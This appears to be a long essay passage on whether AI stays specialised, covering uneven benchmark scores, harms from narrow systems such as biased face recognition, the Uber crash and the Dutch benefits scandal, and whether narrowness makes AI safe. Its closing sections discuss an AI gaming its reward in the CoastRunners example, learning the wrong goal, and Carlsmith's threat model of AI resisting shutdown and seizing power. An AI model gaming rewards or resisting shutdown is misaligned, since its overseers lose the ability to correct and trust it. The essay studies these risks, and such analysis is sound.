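Models can be much better at some tasks than others even when their scores share a strong common factor. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on a mathematics test and 10, 20 and 30 on a test of reading clocks. The correlation is perfect, so the first component accounts for all the variation, yet the best model misreads seven clocks in ten. The factor studies compare models with one another, and they rescale the scores on each test, which removes differences between the tests' averages.

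Actual models show this kind of gap. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, notes that Gemini Deep Think won olympiad gold, while the top model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. If VentureBeat is right that the 50.1% score was also Gemini Deep Think's, the same model produced both results. A GPT model scored 50.6%. The clock test, ClockBench, has 720 questions on 180 clock designs. The survey appeared in April 2026, so it does not cover models released since.

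To read a clock, a model has to find the hands, judge where they point and convert the positions into a time. If it got each of these three steps right 80% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would read 51% of clocks correctly. The score could therefore reflect moderate skill at every step rather than the complete lack of one ability.

Clock reading is also easy to check. A short program could draw millions of clocks, each with a known time, and reward correct readings, so a lack of possible tests can't explain the weakness. It may persist because few customers need the skill and developers have put little work into it, as the contingent view predicts. But the deep view also allows for weak spots, since a single reasoning ability would be little help to a model that couldn't see the hands accurately.

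Performance in science is similarly uneven. The Stanford HAI survey found that leading models beat human chemists on average on a chemistry benchmark, but scored below 20% at replicating astrophysics research. This gap doesn't by itself show that the models lack knowledge of astrophysics, because the tasks also differ in length and difficulty. A chemistry question may need one answer, while a replication can fail at any of many steps.

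Robots do worse still, succeeding at 12% of household tasks, although they reach 89.4% on RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. This gap shows that skill in a predictable setting transfers badly to an ordinary home. It is weaker evidence about general models, because a robot can also fail through a poor gripper, a missing sensor or slow control software.

### Games designed to be new

Old benchmarks can't easily show which view is right, because developers may have trained their models on similar questions. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to reduce this problem. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. The foundation keeps the games it uses for scoring private.

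When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September the foundation reported two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, obtained on the same day with different harnesses, the software that passes a model each new screen of the game and returns its moves to the test. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every provider, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model retains from earlier in the game.

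The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparison with other models. Even that is a very large gain in six months on games that developers had not seen, and a collection of unrelated skills would not obviously produce it. But the general format was public, so developers could have built similar practice games. A model trained on thousands of these might be good at unfamiliar puzzle games without being any better at unfamiliar legal or medical problems.

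Astra's parameters were the same in both runs, so they don't explain the 37-point gap between its scores. Managing earlier information better might help with any long task, in which case the higher score reflects a broad ability of the whole system. If the improvement were limited to games like these, it would look more like the task-specific engineering of 2016. Testing both kinds of harness on other long, unfamiliar tasks would help show which is the case.

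### LeCun, Hassabis and human generality

Both views take human intelligence as an example of general ability. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who was then leaving Meta, rejected that assumption on a podcast in late 2025. According to The Decoder, he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, which he said only appears general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

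Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, set out the argument at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They hold that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered to survival, such as moving about and understanding a scene, and that people mistake this range for generality because they rarely notice what they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is a great chess player only by human standards, since ordinary software beats him easily.

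Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every possible environment. Hassabis considers the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

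They are probably right about the fraction, but it matters less than they suggest. Most possible problems, like most labellings in the no-free-lunch theorem, are chaotic, and nobody wants them solved. A person or a model could fail at nearly all of them and still be able to learn almost every useful job. Hassabis's idealised brain has unlimited time and memory, so it is also weak evidence of how readily real skills transfer.

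Goldfeder and colleagues' practical argument for specialisation is that resources are limited. A system that uses all its capacity for one task should beat a system of the same size that divides its capacity among many. Training on several tasks can also cause "negative transfer", where improving at one task makes the system worse at another. They therefore expect a single system that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry to lose to specialists at each task. However, they acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, so one can't tell in advance from their argument which tasks should be trained together.

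They also argue that even apparently general models rely on specialisation inside, citing models that send each input to a particular subset of their parameters. This design saves computation, but the paper doesn't show that the subsets match skills a person would recognise, such as law or arithmetic. If they did, that would support the contingent view, though customers would still be buying one broad model.

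This proposal differs from the 2016 forecast. Goldfeder and colleagues want systems that first learn generic knowledge from unlabelled data and then specialise quickly. Their suggested goal, which they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, is a system that can learn to exceed people at any human task and to do useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires a new skill. A system that did well on this measure would need a great deal of transfer, even if it ended up as a specialist.

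Hassabis does not claim that existing models are as general as he thinks people are. In January 2026 he said they were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). By Google's developer conference later that year, he thought AGI was possible within five years (The Decoder, 2026). His colleague Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead the Gemini programme, said that models were strong at programming and mathematics and that their reasoning kept getting more general.

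### What would decide the question

Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data, and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. A strong correlation would favour the deep view. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they cannot tell which benchmarks are unusual for it. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make models look more uneven than they are.

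A controlled experiment would avoid much of this. A developer could take three copies of one pre-trained model, leave the first alone, train the second with reinforcement learning on programming only, and give the third the same amount of reinforcement learning spread over a dozen fields. The developer would then test all three in fields that neither kind of training had covered, such as reading clocks, reviewing contracts and playing unfamiliar games. The copies would share their size, date, developer and pre-training, so none of those could explain a difference in their results.

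If the programming copy improved by 20 points on new programming problems and by 10 or 15 points in the untouched fields, a large part of what it had learned would be shared ability. If it gained nothing in the untouched fields, and the third copy improved only in its own dozen fields, a bundle of separate skills would be the better description. The answer might well lie between these and differ by field. For example, programming might help mathematics more than it helps vision. Repeating the experiment with larger models would show whether transfer grows with scale.

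The result would also affect forecasts of progress. Epoch AI observes that in the contingent world, developers must pay for every improvement on every benchmark. Models could keep improving at everything, but only as long as investors kept funding the training tasks.

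## Which of the expected harms from specialised systems have occurred?

Those who forecast that AI would stay specialised also listed the harms they expected. The panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) and the National Science and Technology Council, which wrote for the White House, agreed on most of them.

| Expected harm | AI100 panel | White House committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
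| Biased decisions | Discrimination by race or sexual orientation, learned from biased data | Skewed risk scores in courts, and hiring models that repeat past prejudice |
| Loss of privacy | Camera surveillance, drones and predictive policing | A policy area to watch |
| Unsafe machines | Crashes of self-driving cars | Failures when a system leaves the "closed world" of the laboratory |
| Displaced workers | Taxi and truck drivers, for example | Low-wage workers worst affected |
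| Weapons | Outside the study's scope | Legal and ethical risks of reducing direct human control |

Neither group considered these harms inevitable. The AI100 panel thought well-designed programs might discriminate less than people do, partly because programs are easier to audit.

### Face recognition

A face recognition program turns two photographs into lists of numbers and compares the lists to give the pair a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and any pair that scores above it counts as a match. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person.

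In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured how these errors differ between groups. They ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs from sources such as visa applications, border crossings and police files. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. On good-quality photographs, the rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian faces and lowest for Eastern European ones. Women had more false positives than men. False negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3.

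Some algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training data matters. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* also gives under-representation in training as a possible cause. Developers can cause such errors without intending to. The White House report borrowed an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a program learns to detect false names. Invented names are often unique, so the program treats a unique first name as a sign that the name is false, and it flags real people from a small ethnic group whose names are also rare in the data.

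However, some highly accurate algorithms for searching databases had no detectable bias in false positives. Grother and colleagues also objected that critics of face recognition often cited studies of programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, which is a different technology.

Even a low error rate produces many mistakes in a large database. If a program compares one photograph with a million photographs of other people, and each comparison has a 0.1% chance of a false match, the expected number of wrong candidates is 1,000. If the right person is also in the database and the program finds him, he is one of about 1,001 candidates, so a match by itself is very weak evidence.

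Good algorithms have false positive rates well below 0.1%. To compare false positives, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall rate of 0.003%, which would produce 30 wrong candidates in a million comparisons. A group with ten times that rate would get 300. This calculation applies only to programs that search by making separate comparisons, and NIST warns that some search algorithms work differently.

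In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours. A face recognition program had compared a poor image of a shoplifter with official photographs and returned Williams's old driving-licence picture as a possible match. Police put the picture in a photographic line-up, and a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video picked him out. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that police would not arrest people based on face recognition alone.

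Police searches often use no threshold, so the program returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, even if the culprit is not in the database. A person then has to judge the candidates, and Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people often do this poorly and that their ability varies widely. Williams's arrest therefore depended both on a bad match and on officers who treated a candidate as a suspect.

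### The British police tests

British police forces search for suspects among the more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (October 2025) gave the results of an official test of the Cognitec algorithm used in those searches. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody pictures, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White people.

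When the volunteer was in the database and the laboratory applied no threshold, the right picture came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The differences between groups appeared once there was a threshold:

| Group | False positives at a threshold of 0.8 | Correct matches found at a threshold of 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

At the lower threshold, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The exact ratio between the rates for White and Black people is uncertain, because a rate of 0.04% would mean fewer than two false positives even across all 3,914 searches. But the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

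At a threshold of 0.9, the algorithm produced no false positives for anyone, but it missed about 8% of the people it should have found. According to Wilding and Boffey, police forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and they successfully lobbied to keep using the biased one.

A false positive puts people at risk if their custody photographs resemble the suspect. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, said that manual checks had always reduced the risk of investigating the wrong person, but the National Physical Laboratory did not test those checks. The government also had not told the data protection regulator, the ICO, about the bias. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given the regulator's frequent contact with the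 Home Office and the police.

The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025), published in December, states that in a second test by the same laboratory, the new algorithm had settings that gave high accuracy with no significant variation between groups. The laboratory also tested Corsight's Apollo 4, which matches faces in live video. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no significant differences between groups at two of the three thresholds considered for operational use and gives no result for the lowest. A test with a few hundred volunteers can miss a small difference, but it would probably detect one as large as Cognitec's. Biased face recognition was therefore a real harm that police could have largely avoided with a higher threshold or a better algorithm.

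### Privacy

More accurate facial recognition does much less to protect privacy, because a live camera has to measure every passing face to find the few on a watchlist. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, reports that police in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces this way in 2024. They also made 252,798 searches with images of suspects.

The Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition cameras in London produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, which led to 962 arrests. Ten of the alerts were false. POST gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%, which would mean the cameras scanned roughly 3.3 million faces, or about 3,500 for every arrest.

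These alerts were far more reliable than the candidates in the million-face example, as expected with a strict threshold and a short list of wanted people. But almost everyone whose face the cameras measured was of no interest to the police, which is close to the AI100 panel's fear of innocent people "being unjustifiably monitored". In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use it. The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The ruling did not ban the technology, and police use has grown since.

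### Driving

On the night of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, about 100 metres away. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

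Uber's engineers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited for one second because Uber had added a delay to prevent needless hard braking. The National Science and Technology Council had warned about this kind of failure, in which machines meet situations their designers had not anticipated.

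The board nevertheless named the human safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone. The board also listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. The driver's job was to catch the specialised system's failures, but she had stopped paying attention, as people tend to do when a machine usually works.

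Waymo's record has been much better. The company's data to June 2025 cover 96 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Its cars had 91% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and 80% fewer that caused any injury, than Waymo estimates human drivers would have had on similar roads. These are the company's own figures, although a journal has published Waymo's analysis of the first 56.7 million miles. The distance is too short to establish whether the cars cause fewer deaths, because American drivers average only a little over one fatality per 100 million miles.

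Specialised systems still make mistakes in unfamiliar situations. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Every car had the fault because they all ran the same program, but one update could correct them all, whereas human drivers each have to learn separately.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past childcare benefit applications to predict which new ones contained mistakes. Officials then manually reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection authority ruled that this was discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. Amnesty International found that the reviewing officials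 received no explanation of why an application had scored high.

A high score could bring a family to the authority's attention, but it did not determine how the authority then treated the family. Under the authority's reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019, parents could lose the whole year's benefit over a small error, such as leaving part of a childcare bill unpaid. Some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry described the treatment of parents as an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

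Investigators also treated all the clients of certain childcare agencies as suspected fraudsters, which didn't require a learned score. The law and the people who enforced it determined the size of the repayment demands, so if the authority had chosen families at random and applied the same rules, it would still have ruined many of them. The model added to the harm by directing more of that treatment at people without Dutch nationality and by making the selection look objective.

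### Recommendation systems

The AI100 panel discussed recommendation systems under entertainment. It worried that media companies might become "Big Brothers" that control which ideas each person sees, but the only mechanism it offered was the collection of data about people's preferences.

A typical recommendation system predicts how likely a user is to watch, like or share each available item, multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, and adds the results. This score doesn't measure whether the user is better off for seeing the item. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a share has a weight of 5. A calm video with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a share scores 0.25. An infuriating one with a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a share scores 0.35, so the system shows it first.

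Courts have disagreed about who is responsible for the consequences. In February 2025 an American appeals court rejected a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston, ruling that a federal law protecting websites from liability for their users' posts also covered the way Facebook arranged them. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a simple, lasting way to choose a feed that does not rely on profiling them. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said they had harmed her mental health.

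The Los Angeles verdict concerned one person's use of a whole product, including endless scrolling and autoplay as well as recommendations, so it does not show how much of the harm the algorithm caused. Experiments have found at most modest effects on political attitudes. In a study of the 2020 American election, researchers replaced the ranked feeds of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months and found no significant change in polarisation. In a 2025 experiment on X, researchers moved hostile political posts up or down people's feeds for about ten days, which changed feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The evidence that recommendation systems have harmed particular users is therefore stronger than the evidence that they have transformed public opinion.

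### Weapons

The White House report said the United States had used autonomy in weapons for decades. It described greater precision and "safer, more humane military operations" as possible benefits, and it recommended keeping such weapons within international humanitarian law.

In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between small drones and their pilots. Some drones now carry a vision model, so the pilot can select a target on the screen and the drone can follow it for the last few hundred metres without a signal. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The vision model is a narrow system in the 2016 sense of the term, and a person still chooses the target.

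Lavender, a program reportedly used in Gaza, worked more like the Dutch risk score. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had rated people by their resemblance to known militants and had marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. They said a check of a sample had found that about 10% were mistakes, and that staff often spent only about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack. If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants and said analysts had to verify each target independently. The officers' figures come from anonymous testimony, so they are much less reliable than those for face recognition or driving.

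According to Infobae, the third AI100 report, published in November 2026, says that attackers in active conflicts have already used lethal weapons without any person taking part in the decision to strike. The report calls for new rules of combat.

### Jobs

Driving was the clearest example of predicted job loss in the 2016 AI100 report. The panel expected AI to replace tasks before whole jobs in most fields, but thought it was "poised to replace" people who drive taxis and trucks. Ten years later, there are thousands of robotaxis. The number of heavy-truck drivers in the United States rose from about 1.9 million in 2016 to about 2.2 million in 2024.

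The best evidence of displacement comes from elsewhere. Researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab used payroll records to follow workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. Infobae reports that by June 2026, employment in this group was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of people the same age in less exposed jobs. This gap can reflect growth in the less exposed jobs as well as decline in the exposed ones, and the decline may come entirely from reduced hiring rather than dismissals. For example, if employment fell from 100 to 85 in the exposed jobs and grew from 100 to 105 in the others, the gap would be 19%, although employment in the exposed jobs had fallen by only 15%.

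Stanford HAI provides a more direct figure, finding that the number of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% since 2024, while the number of older developers kept growing. The lab's measures of exposure are based on what language models can do or what people use them for, so any effect found with them comes more from general-purpose models than from the specialised systems of 2016.

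Other studies have found little or no effect. The third AI100 report cites research by Anthropic in 2026 that found no increase in unemployment in exposed occupations, although companies were hiring young people more slowly. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys on chatbot use to official records for about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates ruled out an average change of more than a couple of percent. The Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of American occupations had not changed unusually fast in the three years after ChatGPT's release.

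These results conflict less than they appear to. The Danish study mostly covered people who already had jobs, and its records ended before the latest models appeared. A fall in entry-level hiring could also be too small to show up in national totals. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, which could account for part of the gap in programming. The Stanford researchers tried to account for this by comparing workers within the same company, and the gap remained. That remaining gap is reasonable evidence that AI has reduced opportunities for beginners in some occupations, though it is only weak evidence of a wider effect.

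The White House committee expected automation to hurt low-wage workers most and to widen the gap between people with more and less education. Customer service partly fits that prediction, but programming does not. The AI100 panel was more accurate in a less prominent passage, which noted that AI was "creeping into" professional services and had already automated parts of first-year lawyers' work. Both groups identified job losses as a risk, but their main examples largely featured the wrong workers and the wrong technology.

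### Cloned voices and faked images

In 2016 neither group gave much thought to convincing fakes. The AI100 panel foresaw a "proliferation of AI-created media", but it discussed the effect on people's taste in entertainment. It also noted that political campaigns were using AI to target "robocalls", automated telephone calls meant to discourage people from voting, but it did not mention that the calls might imitate someone else's voice.

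In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A voice-cloning model learns from many speakers how voices vary, so it needs only a short sample to imitate a new one. In 2023, Microsoft researchers described a model that needed three seconds of audio. Such a model can be entirely narrow, because it only has to turn text into speech.

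Thieves have used the same techniques. Early in 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what seemed to be the finance director and several colleagues, all of them fakes. The employee then transferred about $25 million to the criminals.

The total cost is harder to establish. According to Infobae, the third AI100 report cites an FBI figure of almost $21 billion for American losses to internet crime and fraud in 2025. That was 26%, or about $4.3 billion, more than the year before, and the report attributes much of the increase to AI. Any estimate of AI's share is uncertain, because victims often cannot tell whether a message or voice was artificial.

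The panel also states that fake intimate images made without consent increased by 1,600%, or 17-fold, between 2023 and 2025. Many came from "nudify" apps that do nothing else, but early in 2026 large numbers of people used Grok, the general chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. Specialised and general systems can both cause this harm, and the reports of 2016 could have anticipated it without expecting general-purpose models.

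### What incident counts measure

Stanford HAI counted 362 documented AI incidents in its latest annual survey, up 55% from 233 in 2024. People reported more harm, but AI did not necessarily become more dangerous to use, because use was also growing quickly. If use doubled over the same period, incidents per use would have fallen by 22%.

Incident counts are also hard to interpret because they don't reflect the scale of each incident. Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection, group press reports about the same event under one entry. The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) is one of two reports there about bias in the national police system. The bias affected an unknown number of searches over several years but counts as one incident. A chatbot that embarrasses one company can also count as one incident.

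Databases of this kind depend on someone noticing a harm and a journalist writing about it. A person refused a loan by a biased model may never learn why, whereas a robotaxi crash happens where people can see it. The AI100 panel predicted in 2016 that self-driving accidents would attract more attention than ordinary ones, so a count drawn from the press will probably over-represent self-driving accidents. The total also combines specialised and general systems, so it can't show which kind caused the increase.

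Incident databases are still useful for learning that a type of failure exists and how it happened. An engineer could read about the school buses in Austin and test another company's cars for the same fault. Comparing risks also requires knowing how often people used the system without harm. American regulators require companies to report crashes of self-driving cars, and Waymo publishes its mileage, so anyone can calculate its crash rate. POST gives the number of British police searches made in 2024, but an incident database cannot show how many led officers to the wrong person.

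## Does being specialised make a system safe?

Specialised systems have produced biased face searches and fatal crashes, so being narrow doesn't make a system harmless. A more defensible claim is that a narrow system cannot cause a catastrophe or escape human control, because it lacks the abilities needed to do either. The AI100 panel's reassurance that AI posed no "imminent threat" depended on a similar claim.

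### The argument at full strength

The argument that specialised systems are safe is strongest for a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans. It can only produce a score for each scan, so it cannot send an email or move money. Hospitals give it one known kind of input, so its maker can test it across the conditions in which it will be used. It has no aims beyond scoring the scan, and it has no information about the radiologists who check its work, so it cannot set out to deceive them.

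If a system fails on a share *p* of inputs, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so passing 3,000 tests gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The calculation assumes that the tests come from the same range of conditions the system will meet in use. A chatbot has no fixed range of conditions, and inspecting its reasoning is not yet a good substitute for testing, since in 2024 the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* described techniques for explaining a general-purpose model's outputs as severely limited.

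Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a reason in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) to expect narrow systems to stay narrow even as they become very capable. He argues that every ability uses computing power, so a developer who penalises that use will remove abilities the task doesn't need. His example is an efficient translation system, which will never plan a vehicle's route. He concludes that skills far from a system's task will be "reliably absent", even if nobody can interpret the network's inner workings. This conclusion depends on the task being limited in space, time and scope, and on the developer also penalising side-effects.

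The translation example is less convincing now that developers can sell one general-purpose model for many uses. But Drexler's point about information still holds. For example, a chess engine trained only on chess positions cannot write a fraudulent email, however well it plays.

Genuine narrowness does rule out one important danger. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examines the possibility that AI systems could permanently take power from humanity. He put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. The systems that worry him have three properties:

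- They outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- They make and carry out plans using a model of the world.
- That model is good enough to show what would follow from gaining power or being switched off.

A system with all three properties might resist being switched off simply because that would stop it from finishing its task. AlphaGo makes plans, but its model of the world covers only the board, so it cannot represent the person who might unplug it. Carlsmith points out that a system which doesn't seek power can still do a lot of harm but won't resist attempts to stop it, just as a damaged nuclear plant is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleaning. Narrowness does not protect against damage that happens before anyone intervenes, or against people who intend harm.

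### The boat that did not finish the race

In December 2016, a few months after the AI100 report, OpenAI described a program it had trained to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. Players normally try to finish the course ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the way, and OpenAI rewarded the program for its score. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets whenever they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet on average the program scored 20% more than human players.

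The program had no aims beyond the task OpenAI had specified, but that was not the task OpenAI wanted done. Correcting the score would solve that problem. The problem is harder when the score is right and the program still learns the wrong thing. Carlsmith imagines a system trained to reach the exit of a maze, where a green arrow marks every exit in training. The system may learn to find green arrows instead, and in a maze with the arrow somewhere else, it would then go to the arrow rather than the exit.

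A tester could watch three thousand successful runs and see no sign of this if every test maze also had its arrow at the exit. The premise about testing therefore holds only if the tester knows which features of the conditions matter. A narrow task makes those features easier to identify but does not guarantee that the tester will identify them.

A specialised system can still do only as much damage as its outputs allow. The boat program could only steer a simulated boat, and anyone watching could see the fault. A bad objective is more serious when the system controls something valuable or when the harm doesn't show up in its measure of success, as with a feed that promotes infuriating videos because people share them.

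### Drug and protein design

Some narrow abilities are dangerous in themselves. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company, uses machine learning to propose new drugs, and its software normally avoids toxic compounds. For a Swiss conference on the security risks of new science, Fabio Urbina and colleagues set the software to favour toxic compounds instead. They reported in 2022 that it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their criteria in less than six hours, including known chemical warfare agents.

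The researchers made none of the compounds, so the toxicity of the new ones is only predicted. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and skill, and international rules restrict many of the relevant chemicals. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that a useful design tool can be misused than that the tool would enable an attack. Urbina and colleagues recommended controlled access to such models, ethics training for scientists and a way to report suspected misuse.

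Companies that make DNA to order provide a safeguard outside the model by using software to check whether a requested sequence resembles one from a known toxin or dangerous virus. Protein design tools can propose proteins whose sequences look different but that might still work the same way. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere used such tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, entirely on computers, and found that some screening programs missed many of them.

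The group shared the problem with the screening companies before publishing and helped them improve their software. The improved programs caught, on average, about 97% of the variants judged most likely to keep their function. Nobody made the proteins, so the study can't show how many of the remaining 3% would have worked. An independent biosecurity organisation now controls access to the sensitive data.

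Developers can also restrict what a model learns. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA released in 2025. This follows Drexler's principle that a system cannot use information it has never received. The protection lasts only until someone trains the model on the excluded data.

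In these cases, every premise of the argument can be true. The tools have a limited kind of output, no model of their overseers and no aims of their own, and they may pass every test of accuracy. The ability that makes them useful also makes them dangerous, so removing unrelated abilities doesn't help. Drexler accepts this, writing that AI services could empower "bad actors" in expected and unexpected ways. An attack also requires more than the design tool, so a check at the DNA supplier can reduce the risk without changing the tool.

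### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several percent in a few minutes and then recovered most of the loss. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day. The market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their account that September.

According to the regulators, an investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion and tied to an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to one another.

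This created a feedback loop. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the selling program would offer 900 in the next. If fast traders then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 20,000, the program would offer 1,800, even though no new long-term buyer had appeared. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders accounted for over 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

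An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover. But the disruption had already spread to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of minutes earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

The exchange that ran the futures market objected that the firm's sales were too small a share of trading to explain the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, saying his deceptive orders had contributed to it. He pleaded guilty the next year. These disputes are more about what started the fall than about whether the programs' reactions to one another made it worse.

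The flash crash is a serious problem for the premise about testing. A firm can test its program against past market data, but those data don't include other programs' responses to it. Twenty programs form 190 pairs, before counting larger groups, and no single owner can test them all. Drexler expected unintended interactions among AI services to be routine, and thought researchers would learn from them. This partly happened in markets, where regulators introduced new limits on sudden price movements after 2010. But markets could recover because an exchange could pause trading and cancel bad trades, and a missile strike can't be reversed in that way.

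### Can specialised systems add up to an agent?

The programs in the flash crash had no shared plan, but people could also combine specialised systems deliberately. Drexler thought such a combination, which he called "comprehensive AI services", could provide all the benefits of AGI without a single powerful agent. One service might translate, another might design machines, and others might develop new services on request. The collection as a whole would be generally intelligent, although each service did a limited job.

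Drexler argues that a collection of specialised services need not behave as one agent, even if every service in it pursues a goal rationally. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising a single quantity. The theorem doesn't extend to groups. If three agents rank the options X, Y and Z as XYZ, YZX and ZXY, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking even though each agent's own ranking is consistent.

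Drexler also points out that people can consult competing services, or have one service propose a plan and another look for flaws in it. Some services are fixed functions, which give the same output for the same input and keep no memory between jobs, so they cannot negotiate with other services or adapt to a shared scheme.

Carlsmith shows how a company might nevertheless build an agent from such parts. To automate a chief executive's planning, it could connect four systems:

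1. One predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings.
2. Another generates plans that score well on that prediction.
3. Another predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical.
4. Another divides an approved plan into tasks and assigns them to further systems.

None of the four systems works to increase the company's earnings on its own, but together they do, because the company combined them for that purpose. If the company later removed the legality check, the three remaining systems would be unchanged and would still pass their individual tests, but the combined system would be more dangerous.

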